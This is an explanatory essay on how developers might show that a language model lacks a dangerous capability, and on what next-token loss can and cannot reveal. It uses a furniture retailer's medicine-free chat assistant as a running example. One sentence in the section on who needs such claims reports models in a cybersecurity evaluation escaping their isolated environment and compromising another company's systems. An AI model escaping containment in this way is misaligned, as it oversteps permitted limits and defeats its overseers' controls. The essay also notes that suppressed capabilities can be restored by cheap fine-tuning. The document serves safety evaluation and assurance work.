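# Guaranteeing that a language model lacks a dangerous capability, and what next-token loss can and cannot show

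## What it means for a language model to lack a capability

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some of what these models can do would cause serious harm if misused, so developers, regulators and customers sometimes want assurance that a model lacks a particular capability. A capability is something a model can do under stated conditions of prompting, tools, number of attempts and further training, whether or not it normally does it. Saying that a model lacks a capability therefore means that no approach those conditions permit would get the model to do it, including approaches nobody has tried.

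Suppose, as a harmless example, that a furniture retailer wants a chat assistant that knows no medicine, because its lawyers do not want customers taking medical advice from the assistant.

### How a language model comes by its abilities

Developers first fix a vocabulary of tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) describes the function as taking a list of tokens and returning a score for every token in the vocabulary. Surrounding software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the list and runs the function again, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 runs.

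The weights start as random numbers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer feeds the model enormous quantities of text and adjusts the weights to raise the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next. This reduces next-token loss, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token. Nobody writes a rule about medicine, but text gathered from the web includes pharmacology lectures, patient forums and nursing exams, and a model can lower its loss by giving a high probability to "vitamin C" after "sailors with scurvy need". Unless somebody took steps to prevent it, the retailer's assistant learned medicine along with the other subjects in its training text.

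A freshly pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, turns it into an assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers, a human rater or an automatic check scores them, and the next update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers use both methods to teach skills and refusal. The retailer could fine-tune its assistant on a few thousand conversations in which a salesperson politely declines to discuss symptoms.

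A model can also gain abilities after training, through the documents and tools it is given. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "scaffolding" for the memory, tools and feedback that people build around a model. It cites Google's Gemini 1.5, which learned to translate from English into Kalamang, a language new to it, from instructional material in its prompt. It also describes a model that could already add, and could multiply once the prompt explained the whole procedure. An assistant with no medical knowledge in its weights might likewise gain medical abilities from a pharmacology handbook or a web search.

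Whether that counts as the model's own capability depends on what we count as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin count only the core function as the model and treat filters, standing instructions and tools as background conditions. They also separate what the model can do from what a person can do by using it. For example, a model that cannot write malware on its own may still enable an inexperienced programmer to write it.

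### What a model can do and what it tends to do

If the retailer's assistant declines medical questions, that reflects its tendencies. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call such tendencies propensities and give a formal reason for distinguishing them from capabilities. A standard statistical model of test results puts the chance of success at σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's capability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply failure changes to success, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More capability never lowers that chance, but a propensity can be too weak or too strong. In their example, the choice is between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so a very cautious model and a reckless one both choose badly, even if both can do the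 arithmetic.

A model can therefore fail a test because it lacks the ability or because a tendency got in the way. To account for this, Harding and Sharadin say that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not assume that a model tries to do anything. On this definition, an evaluator who gets 500 refusals from an assistant has not yet tested its medical ability.

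Cognitive scientists similarly distinguish competence from performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she misunderstands the wording of the question, and notes that prompt format or output limits can make a model fail in the same way. Anwar and colleagues observe that safety fine-tuning also often suppresses a capability without removing it, so a model can score poorly on a test of something it can still do.

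### Four conditions that look alike from outside

Suppose a customer asks the assistant for the usual adult dose of a common painkiller and gets no useful answer. Any of four conditions would produce that result.

- The capability never formed. The training text held no medicine, or too little to learn from, and no way of asking brings out what the weights do not contain.
- The capability is present, but ordinary prompts do not bring it out. A request laid out like a page from a nursing textbook gets the dose, or the fortieth attempt does.
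- Someone suppressed or removed the capability, and someone else can restore it at a known cost, say two hundred medical questions with answers and an afternoon of fine-tuning on a rented machine.
- The capability is present and an outside filter blocks it. A separate program reads every reply and deletes anything medical. Whoever runs the model without that program has a model that knows medicine.

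Telling these conditions apart requires elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools, more attempts or fine-tuning. Published definitions do not always separate the conditions. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or direct steering of the model can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Under that usage, an assistant that recovers its medical knowledge after an afternoon of fine-tuning might count as lacking that knowledge beforehand. This may be good enough for a retailer that keeps the weights on its own servers, but it is not good enough for one that releases them to the public.

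A capability that never formed differs only in degree from one that can be restored, because a model that has never seen medicine can also learn it, given textbooks and enough computing. Removal has been thorough if relearning the subject takes about as much data and computing as learning it for the first time. Anwar and colleagues add that evaluators cannot always tell whether a clever prompt revealed an ability or taught it on the spot, as with multiplication.

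### The form of a full claim of absence

The claim "the assistant knows no medicine" is too vague to check. To make it checkable, the claimant must specify the tasks, the conditions of access, the highest success rate they will tolerate, and the confidence the evidence supports.

The tasks need a set of questions and a rule for what counts as success. "Medicine" might mean passing a licensing examination, sorting urgent symptoms from trivial ones, or spotting a dangerous combination of drugs, and failure at one is weak evidence about another. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a man who claims to recognise forged Ming vases. Testing him on Yuan vases bears on his claim only if the two kinds are sufficiently alike. For dangerous tasks, the description must also cover circumstances outside the model. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), the Center for Strategic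 and International Studies asks evaluators to name the harmful outcome, the actor and their existing resources, the bottleneck the model removes, and the physical constraints that remain.

Conditions of access cover who is asking, what interface, documents and tools they use, how many times they can ask, and whether they can fine-tune the model. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) includes these conditions in its definition of a capability, which is what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol".

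Requiring a success rate of zero is rarely realistic. Blind guessing scores 25 per cent on questions with four options, and a program that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities will occasionally produce a right answer by chance. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds, a vanishingly small one below which success is practically impossible and a higher one above which it is reliable. Many tasks fall between the two, so evidence that a model is unreliable at a task does not show that it is unable to do it. A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, and one success is enough for a user who can recognise the right answer.

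A claim that a model lacks a capability needs a confidence level because every test is a sample. If the assistant fails all of 149 questions drawn at random, an evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that it would succeed on less than 2 per cent of the whole set when prompted in the same way. This result does not apply to untested prompts.

Put together, the retailer's claim might run as follows:

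> The assistant correctly answers no more than 2 per cent of short-answer questions drawn at random from a national licensing examination for doctors. This limit applies when any customer asks the questions in text through the shop's website, with no medical documents or outside tools and at most 100 attempts per question. The evidence supports this claim with 95 per cent confidence.

Let E be the set of methods that the conditions of access allow, and s(e) the share of the tasks on which the model succeeds under method e. The claim is that s(e) ≤ p for every e in E, with confidence c. This is difficult to establish mainly because E contains every prompt a customer might think of, and a test covers only a handful. The retailer's version also leaves fine-tuning out of E, so it would no longer apply if the weights leaked.

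### Whether researchers agree on what a capability is

Anwar and colleagues found in 2024 that the field had no agreed definition of a capability. Researchers mostly inferred capabilities from scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and different choices of questions led to conflicting conclusions about what models could do. Anwar and colleagues wanted a definition that could support rigorous claims that a capability is completely absent, partially present or robustly present, and they discussed three candidates.

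One definition says a model f has a capability if it approximately matches the correct function g over a specified set of inputs A, written f|<sub>A</sub> ≈ g. This is precise, but a result about A doesn't show what the model can do with other inputs. An assistant that fails every medical question in English might answer some correctly in Portuguese. A second definition counts a capability as present if any circuit in the network can perform the task, even if that circuit is never active. This would detect medical knowledge hidden behind trained refusals, if researchers had reliable methods for finding circuits. A third borrows from psychological testing and treats capabilities as statistical factors that explain why scores differ across many models. Those factors may not correspond to anything a doctor would call medical knowledge. According to the paper, prompting and fine-tuning often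 reveal capabilities, but neither can rigorously establish that a model lacks one.

Two years later there are more definitions and no agreement. *Agentic Large Language Models* keeps to competence and performance. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. *The Master Key Hypothesis* requires average performance to be significantly above a baseline and to hold up under small rewordings. Requiring stability makes sense for someone who wants to rely on a model. It is a poor way to establish that a capability is absent, because a dangerous ability that appears under one odd prompt would fail the definition and could still do harm.

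Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, write that the notion of capability behind a benchmark is "rarely articulated or agreed upon". They applied several theories from human testing to the same benchmark results and got systematically different readings, partly because those theories treat mistakes as random noise, whereas a model's mistakes shift with phrasing, sampling settings and the surrounding conversation. For now, anyone who claims that a model lacks a capability has to supply a definition with the claim, as the four-part form does.

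### Who needs such a claim

Civil aviation standards have long called for evidence that ordinary software contains no unintended functions. Under DO-178C, the standard that US and European authorities accept for airborne software, engineers trace source code to written requirements, run tests derived from those requirements, and record which parts of the code the tests executed, known as structural coverage. Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* attributes unexecuted code either to incomplete requirements or to behaviour beyond them. Suppose a programmer had left a drug-dosage calculator in a shop's checkout software. No requirement would mention it, no test of payments or deliveries would run it, and the coverage record would show engineers which lines to inspect.

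A language model has no such lines. Questions about scurvy and table legs pass through the same network. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note that a single test case can give 100 per cent coverage, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE stated in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that the low-level design a machine develops is not directly traceable to functional needs. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) warned that learned networks lack modularity, meaning separate parts with separate jobs, and that methods for making software safe should not be expected to carry over.

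Aviation authorities have changed the evidence they ask for and kept learned components away from the most critical jobs. According to the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, assuring the safety of these systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, asks for evidence that a system performs its intended function safely within a declared operational domain (EASA, 2026). Its detailed specifications, dated November 2025, are still only proposed. The newest draft of its guidance, which was open for comment until August 2026, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and advanced automation (EASA, 2026). SAE International and EUROCAE aimed to publish their joint standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed it as under development. The draft standard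 covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, and it excludes the two most critical levels of airborne software.

The meaning of "unintended" has also shifted. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA, in its meetings with industry, has described unintended behaviour as a model's output for inputs outside its operational design domain. This definition works for the small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, which the FAA has taken through its process. But a chat assistant accepts any text, and nobody knows how to draw a boundary around its inputs that excludes medicine.

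AI developers face a similar demand from their own safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which stricter safeguards apply. A developer that places a model below a threshold may rely on an inability argument, which is that the model is safe to deploy because it cannot do the dangerous task even when helped to try. Containment during testing also depends on inability. CSIS recounts that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had found a way out of their isolated environment, gained internet access and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. The stakes are highest for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The developer cannot recall the copies or make anyone keep the filter, and the conditions of access include any fine-tuning that any downloader can afford.

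Three US state laws impose safety duties on large AI developers, but none of these duties requires a developer to show that a model lacks a capability, and none sets a tolerated success rate or a level of confidence. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers,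 starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). California's law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that chooses to claim its model lacks a dangerous capability needs reasonable grounds.

Researchers and developers disagree about what could justify the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Some think repeated testing, with enough effort to elicit the capability, can support the claim well enough for a decision about deployment. Others would leave the dangerous material out of the training text so that the capability never forms. A related proposal is to train the capability into chosen parameters that the developer can later remove. A stricter view is that only a mathematical proof about the model counts as a guarantee. And some argue that a generally capable model will have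 dangerous capabilities whatever the developer leaves out, so protection has to come from limiting who can use it.

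## What next-token loss reveals about capabilities and what it leaves out

Every pretraining run records the model's next-token loss. The loss carries information about the model's abilities, and researchers have put a good deal of work into extracting it. But the loss is one average over an enormous amount of text, and a dangerous subject may be a tiny part of that text. The retailer therefore can't check whether its assistant has learned medicine just by reading the training log.

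### The formula

For a text of T tokens, next-token loss, whose full name is cross-entropy loss, is

> L = −(1/T) Σ log p(x<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>i−1</sub>)

where p is the model's probability for each token given the ones before it, and the sum runs over all T positions. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum, a token at 50 per cent adds 0.69 nats, and a token at 5 per cent adds 3.0. As Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, explain, the gap between two models' losses is the number of extra nats per token that the weaker one needs to encode the same text. Developers usually compute the loss on text that they kept out of training, and call the result validation loss.

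The same sum can be sorted by subject. Put the recipes in one pile, the court rulings in another, the computer code in a third, and so on. Let w<sub>k</sub> be the share of all tokens in pile k, and L<sub>k</sub> the average loss on that pile. Then

> L = w<sub>1</sub>L<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>L<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>L<sub>n</sub>

This is only a rearrangement, but it separates two problems that people often treat as one when they say loss is no guide to capabilities.

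Two models with the same overall loss L can differ in how well they predict particular kinds of text. Suppose a corpus is half cookery and half pharmacology. A model with a loss of 2.0 on cookery and 3.0 on pharmacology has an overall loss of 2.5, and so does a model with the two figures swapped. If the training log records only the overall loss, it doesn't show which model predicts pharmacology text better.

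The other problem is that loss, as a training objective, has no term that rises when the model becomes better at something dangerous. Each training update moves the weights in a direction that lowers L, and that direction is the sum of the directions that would lower each L<sub>k</sub>, weighted by w<sub>k</sub>. Since every w<sub>k</sub> is positive, training pushes down the loss on text about toxins just as it does on text about table legs, only with less force if there is less text about toxins. A developer who wants to penalize dangerous capabilities has to add a term for them or change the training text.

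Next-token training also pushes a model toward abilities that no text describes, which Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, calls indirect acquisition. To predict what a character in a story will say next, it helps to track what the character wants and which events the character knows about, so training on stories strengthens whatever in the network does this tracking. Nobody has to label or name the skill. Nolfi suggests that a model trained only to predict human text will be limited to kinds of ability that humans have, but says this limit would not rule out superhuman performance or undesirable behaviour. Even if this is right, the limit gives little assurance that a model lacks a dangerous capability, since the humans who wrote the text include toxicologists and people who break into computer networks.

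A model can still lose an ability during training because it has a finite number of weights. If some of them would lower the loss more by serving a common pattern than a rare one, training may reassign them, regardless of how harmful either subject is.

### A subject that makes up one token in 100,000

Suppose pharmacology accounts for 1 token in 100,000 of the retailer's training text, and during part of training the model's loss on pharmacology falls from 3.0 to 2.0 nats while its loss on all other text stays the same. The overall loss falls by 0.00001 × 1.0 = 0.00001 nats, for example from 2.30000 to 2.29999.

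The change on pharmacology itself is large. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the right next token rises from 5 per cent to 13.5 per cent. These gains multiply across tokens, so a particular ten-token answer becomes e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, times as probable.

A formula from Gundlach and colleagues also shows how well average loss hides the pharmacology gain. It estimates how many tokens an ideal observer would need to see to tell which of two models predicts text better, with a 5 per cent chance of error. The number is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. To compare the models before and after the pharmacology gain, the observer would need about 265,000 tokens of ordinary text, but only about three tokens of pharmacology text, where the gap is a full nat. The derivation makes idealised assumptions about how text is distributed, but the ratio between the two figures follows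 from pharmacology's share of the text. Gundlach and colleagues mostly argue that shrinking gaps in loss mean converging abilities, but they allow for exceptions such as elementary arithmetic, where a model must learn a whole body of rules to predict a small set of tokens.

Real differences in loss between models are much larger than 0.00001, but even then the model with the lower loss can do worse after fine-tuning. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained sets of models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each update. In one set, built on the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 design, the usual weight decay of 0.1 gave a validation loss of 2.6088, and 0.3 gave 2.6208. This gap of 0.012 nats is 1,200 times the change in the pharmacology example. After fine-tuning on six reasoning data sets, two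 of them medical, the model at 2.6208 and a third model at 2.7064 both did noticeably better on average than the model at 2.6088.

Within each of these sets, models with lower loss tended to do better after fine-tuning, but no set had more than ten models, and Han and colleagues call the correlations only suggestive. The reversals don't depend on those correlations. They matter for claims that a model lacks a capability because people with access to the model may be able to fine-tune it, and two models that look equally weak at the end of pretraining may differ in how much they gain from a few hours of further training.

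### The case that loss forecasts ability

Two models with the same loss can, mathematically, have quite different abilities. But there is strong empirical evidence that, under one condition, real models with the same loss mostly have similar abilities.

That evidence grew out of scaling laws, which are formulas that predict loss from the resources a developer puts in. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues showed that the loss of language models falls smoothly, over many orders of magnitude, as developers add parameters, text and computing. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues popularised the form that most researchers now use:

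> L = L<sub>0</sub> + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, estimated them for models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. Their values predict a loss of about 2.7 nats for a 600-million-parameter model trained for one pass over 12 billion tokens. Of this, 1.35 would remain however large the model and the corpus, 0.67 comes from the model's limited size, and 0.68 comes from the limited text. Doubling the text would lower the loss to about 2.5.

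The formula's only inputs are amounts, so it would give the same forecast for the retailer's assistant whichever abilities produced the loss of 2.7 nats. Its predictions were also off by about 4 per cent for runs that read each token once. At 2.7 nats, that error is more than 10,000 times the change in loss in the pharmacology example.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt to relate loss to abilities. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same mixture of English and Chinese text, tokenization and basic design. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks of general knowledge, reading comprehension, school and professional examinations, and mathematical word problems. When they plotted scores against loss, models of different sizes fell on the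 same curve, so a small model trained on more text scored about the same as a large model trained on less if both had reached the same loss.

On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, the examinations and the mathematics problems in each language, every model scored no better than guesswork until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores began to improve. Du and colleagues proposed defining an emergent ability as one that is missing from models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss.

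A threshold of this kind would be very useful for assurance, because if a dangerous ability appeared only below a loss of 2.2, a developer could stop training at 2.4 and have grounds to argue that the model lacks it. But people learn where a threshold lies only after some model has crossed it and someone has run the right test. The 2.2 figure is also specific to one corpus and one tokenizer. The tests used ordinary prompts with a few worked examples at most, so they do not show what the models at 2.4 could have done after fine-tuning. Du and colleagues conclude that no one can predict all of a model's abilities by extrapolating from models with higher loss.

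The relation between loss and benchmark scores has held up in newer work. Qin and colleagues studied what happens when developers run short of fresh text. They trained some models on several passes through the same documents and others on machine-written paraphrases, and compared both with models trained on each document once. When they plotted average scores on standard benchmarks against validation loss, the runs fell on a single curve. They conclude that validation loss predicts ability whatever the training strategy.

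These were small models, trained only on text from one corpus or paraphrases of it. The main comparison also averages over several benchmarks, and a rare ability can disappear in an average of scores just as it can in an average of losses. Still, the result is not just a product of one laboratory's set-up. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used over 6,000 saved models, changing one thing at a time, to find out what affects the relation between general loss and loss on benchmark answers. Model size, the length of text a model can take in and the settings of the training algorithm made almost no difference. Changing the set of tokens mattered a little, as did replacing the transformer, the standard network design, with Mamba, a quite different one.

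Changing the training text moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicate documents from a corpus shifted it slightly. Equal loss therefore means roughly equal ability only among models trained on the same data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) state the same rule in *Small-Scale Experiments* and base a method for small-scale experiments on it. They add that the abilities themselves may be hard to know in advance. Equal loss can therefore indicate that two such models have similar abilities, but not what those abilities are.

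This is compatible with the weight-decay result because Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured models after pretraining, whereas Han and colleagues measured them after fine-tuning. Models that perform similarly after pretraining can still differ in what a little fine-tuning would bring out.

The condition fails in exactly the case the retailer cares about. If one developer strips medicine from the training text and another leaves it in, their corpora differ, so equal overall loss does not show whether the two models have the same amount of medical knowledge.

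### Equal loss with unequal abilities

It is easy to find models trained on different data that have the same loss but different capabilities. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of over 50 openly available models from several developers on the same sample of text, correcting for differences in how the models divide text into tokens. Models with the same average loss got different scores on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Ge and colleagues also trained two series of models on the same sources mixed in different proportions. With the same amount of computing, the two series scored differently on some tasks.

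Their remedy was to stop treating every token alike. In the ordinary loss, each token counts equally, whether it is the "of" in "cup of tea" or the last word of a logic puzzle. Ge and colleagues gave each token its own weight:

> C = −(1/M) Σ v<sub>i</sub> log p(x<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>i−1</sub>)

where v<sub>i</sub> is the weight of token i and M is the number of characters in the sample. An S-shaped curve then converts C into a predicted test score. To find the weights, they took a small language model, replaced its final layer with one that outputs a weight for each token, and adjusted that layer until the predicted scores matched the real scores of the smaller models in each family. Then they predicted the scores of larger models that had played no part in the fitting.

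Replacing plain average loss with the weighted version reduced the typical error from about 15 percentage points to about 4 on MMLU, from 24 to 5 on BBH, and from 27 to 8 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Plain loss did slightly better on one of the six benchmarks, HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a scene. For BBH, the most heavily weighted tokens were those a reader could predict only by working something out, such as who holds which ball after a series of swaps.

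The losses on individual tokens contain information about ability, and averaging discards much of it. Ge and colleagues could find the token weights that recover it for mathematics because they already had mathematics scores for dozens of models. For an ability that nobody has tested, there are no scores to fit and no way to learn which tokens are informative.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often loss predicts test scores reliably. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported good results on average. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of the tasks, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, scores got worse, went up and down, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

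The text used to measure loss also mattered. When loss was measured on C4, a web corpus, models trained on another web corpus, RedPajama, seemed to improve faster than models trained on C4 at CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The order reversed when loss was measured on computer code. The details of a test had a similar effect. CommonsenseQA gave an irregular curve in one research group's experiments and a clean one in another's, partly because the groups offered different numbers of answer options.

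Some of this irregularity is probably noise from small models and weak tests. Lourie and colleagues reused data from two existing projects, which they say may share biases, and they present their result as a finding about current practice that better methods might overcome. The 39 per cent figure is best read as describing those 46 tasks in that set-up. But anyone who argues from loss that a model lacks a dangerous ability has to show that the ability belongs with the 18 tasks and not the 28, which requires testing the ability itself on a series of models.

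### Whether sudden jumps come from the metric

Sudden jumps are the most worrying of these patterns for safety, because an evaluator may find no sign of an ability in one model even though the next model has it. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described abilities, such as arithmetic, that were missing from small models and appeared in larger ones, and called them emergent. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps came largely from how researchers scored the answers.

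To illustrate their objection, suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right half the time, independently, it produces the whole answer about once in 1,000 attempts. At 70 per cent per token it succeeds 3 per cent of the time, and at 90 per cent, 35 per cent. Accuracy per token rises steadily, but a chart of whole-answer accuracy stays near zero and then climbs sharply.

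Du and colleagues tested this explanation on the two sets of examination questions in their study. They recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct option, instead of counting right answers. They also computed the Brier score, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct answer. Both measures give partial credit, and both still showed performance starting to improve once loss fell past the threshold. This result is open to dispute because the Brier score was already improving before that point, but Du and colleagues argue that a better Brier score does not always reflect progress on the task.

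On the other side, Mayilvahanan and colleagues provide evidence that loss can reveal improvement that a test score misses. One of their Mamba models never did better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, but its loss on the correct answers fell along the same kind of smooth curve as on tests where it scored well. According to the review in Lourie and colleagues, choosing a better metric removes some jumps in measured performance but not others.

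The choice of metric seems to explain many of the jumps, but not all. Which explanation is right in a given case matters less than one might expect for a claim that a model lacks an ability. If the jump comes from the scoring, the ability was already growing in models that failed the test. If the jump is real, a model can fail the test with no sign that one with slightly lower loss will pass. A finer measurement would help in the first case, but the evaluator would still have to know what to measure.

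### Natural Ungrokking: a rule that came and went

A small experiment from June 2026 shows that a model's abilities can change without the loss curve showing it. Grokking is when a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) studied the reverse, where a model learns a general rule and then stops following it during the same training run.

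Li and Sreedhar tested a model of 11.5 million parameters on the rule that a girl's name calls for "she". They gave it the opening "Sue cried because" and checked whether it gave a higher probability to "she" or to "he". "He" is more common in ordinary web text, so word frequency favors "he" while the name favors "she". As a control, they used openings such as "Tom cried because", where both favor "he".

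By step 925 of 4,400, the model chose correctly on 94 per cent of test sentences it had not seen in training. By step 3,500, its score was near zero. It still got the control sentences right, so it had not lost the ability to handle such sentences in general. The training text had not changed either, and still included examples of girls' names followed by "she". Neither the rise nor the fall was visible in the loss curve, as we would expect from the weighted sum, since few tokens in a web corpus depend on the rule.

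Li and Sreedhar trained the same small network on two corpora, with three amounts of text and three random starting points for each. The rule survived in all nine runs on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories in which girls and "she" are common. It survived in none of the runs on web text, although one ended at 77 per cent, just below their 80 per cent threshold. They also tracked the gap between the log-probabilities of "she" and "he" after girls' names. In the two web runs where this measure was reliable, the gap crossed zero within 100 steps of the collapse in test scores.

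This looks like the competition between patterns described earlier. The common preference for "he" grew stronger and displaced the rule. After seeing the main results, Li and Sreedhar added a check which suggests that the preference did not merely override an intact rule. They tried to read the gender of the name from the network's internal activity at the point where it predicts the pronoun. At the end of training, they succeeded 96 per cent of the time in the surviving runs and 56 per cent in the collapsed runs, where chance would give 50. Their method could have missed a faint signal.

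Next they edited the training text to see whether they could control the outcome. In TinyStories they changed "she" to "he" after girls' names. The rule weakened but did not collapse in any of the three runs when they changed 44 per cent of the cases, and it disappeared in all three when they changed every case. Changing an intermediate share also damaged unrelated grammar, so they discarded that result under their own rules. They repeated the experiment with the rule for choosing between "a" and "an", changing five different shares of the cases, and the average score fell in steps from 96 per cent to zero.

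Li and Sreedhar also tried to recover the rule on web text by adding sentences with girls' names and "she", at up to three times the density that had preserved the rule in TinyStories. No run recovered the rule in a way that passed their controls, even when they concentrated the extra sentences early in training. One run reached 100 per cent while the extra sentences lasted, but lost the rule when they stopped.

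To see whether the effect occurred only in their tiny network, they tested saved checkpoints of public models from other laboratories: five sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and the one-billion-parameter OLMo. All of them learned the rule early. The smaller Pythia models then lost it, the smallest most severely, but models with 410 million parameters or more did not collapse.

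That last result limits how widely the finding applies. The models that raise concerns about weapons or hacking are thousands of times larger than 410 million parameters, and this rule survives in them. A large model might still lose a rarer pattern, but nobody has shown this. The edits to training text covered two rules in one 11.5-million-parameter network, the failed attempt at restoration covered only one of those rules, and the test sentences all came from templates or other artificial sets. Li and Sreedhar registered 42 predictions in advance, of which 22 came true, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored. The failures included both predictions from their theory of how common a rule must be to survive.

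The failed restoration also doesn't show that removed abilities stay removed. The experiment mixed extra sentences into a full pretraining run, which kept reinforcing the competing pattern. Someone who wants to restore an ability can fine-tune on that ability alone. The study does show that a model can gain and lose a general skill without either change being visible in the loss curve, and that a test result from the middle of training may not hold at the end.

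### Loss on a chosen subject

Everything so far concerns the overall average. A developer can instead measure one L<sub>k</sub> directly by computing the loss on pharmacology texts alone. In the worked example, that loss would fall from 3.0 to 2.0, a change large enough to notice easily.

Loss also has a direct mathematical link to ability. Du and colleagues note that the probability a model gives to a correct answer y after a question x is exp(−ℓ), where ℓ is the total loss over the answer's tokens. If the loss on a correct dosage instruction falls from 30 nats to 3, the model goes from almost never writing it to writing it in about one attempt in 20. They say that overall loss cannot stand in for ℓ because a model predicts some documents better than others, and because a question may resemble nothing in the training text.

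Studies of how to remove a capability depend on this kind of measurement. They report loss on the forget domain, which is the subject the model is meant to get worse at. Some convert that loss into a compute ratio, the fraction of a normal model's training compute that would produce the same loss.

The loss on one subject's text is still an average, so it can hide a large improvement on a small share of the tokens. If dosage calculations make up 1 in 1,000 pharmacology tokens, improving the loss on them by one nat lowers the overall pharmacology loss by only 0.001 nats. Subject loss also partly reflects style and vocabulary. A model might predict the phrasing of a drug leaflet well without being able to spot a dangerous drug combination, or it might recognize the combination but predict the leaflet poorly because its layout is unfamiliar.

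Comparisons between model families are even harder. Ge and colleagues tried using the loss on correct test answers to predict scores across their collection of models. On all six benchmarks, it predicted scores less accurately than plain average loss did, which they attribute to differences in the models' training text. The measure is more reliable when a developer compares two models that differ only in whether someone removed the subject.

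The larger limit is that someone has to choose which subjects to measure the loss on. The retailer chose medicine because its lawyers thought of it. If the assistant had learned to defeat the locks on the cabinets it sells, no one would have collected texts on lock-picking and computed the loss on them. This may be tolerable with a good list of hazards, and every developer's list already includes biological weapons and attacks on computer networks. But a list covers only the dangers people have thought of, and an ability produced by Nolfi's indirect route may not correspond to any body of text anyone could collect.

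### Abilities that pretraining loss never measured

Pretraining loss describes a model at the end of pretraining, before developers modify it extensively. Reinforcement learning trains the model to increase the score its own answers receive, rather than the probability it assigns to the next token in human text. Gundlach and colleagues say that this changes the question from how well models learn to what they learn, and they are unsure whether their argument from loss still holds for reinforcement learning. Nolfi similarly distinguishes predicting human text from learning by trial and error, through which a system can find solutions that no human has written down. His example is AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself.

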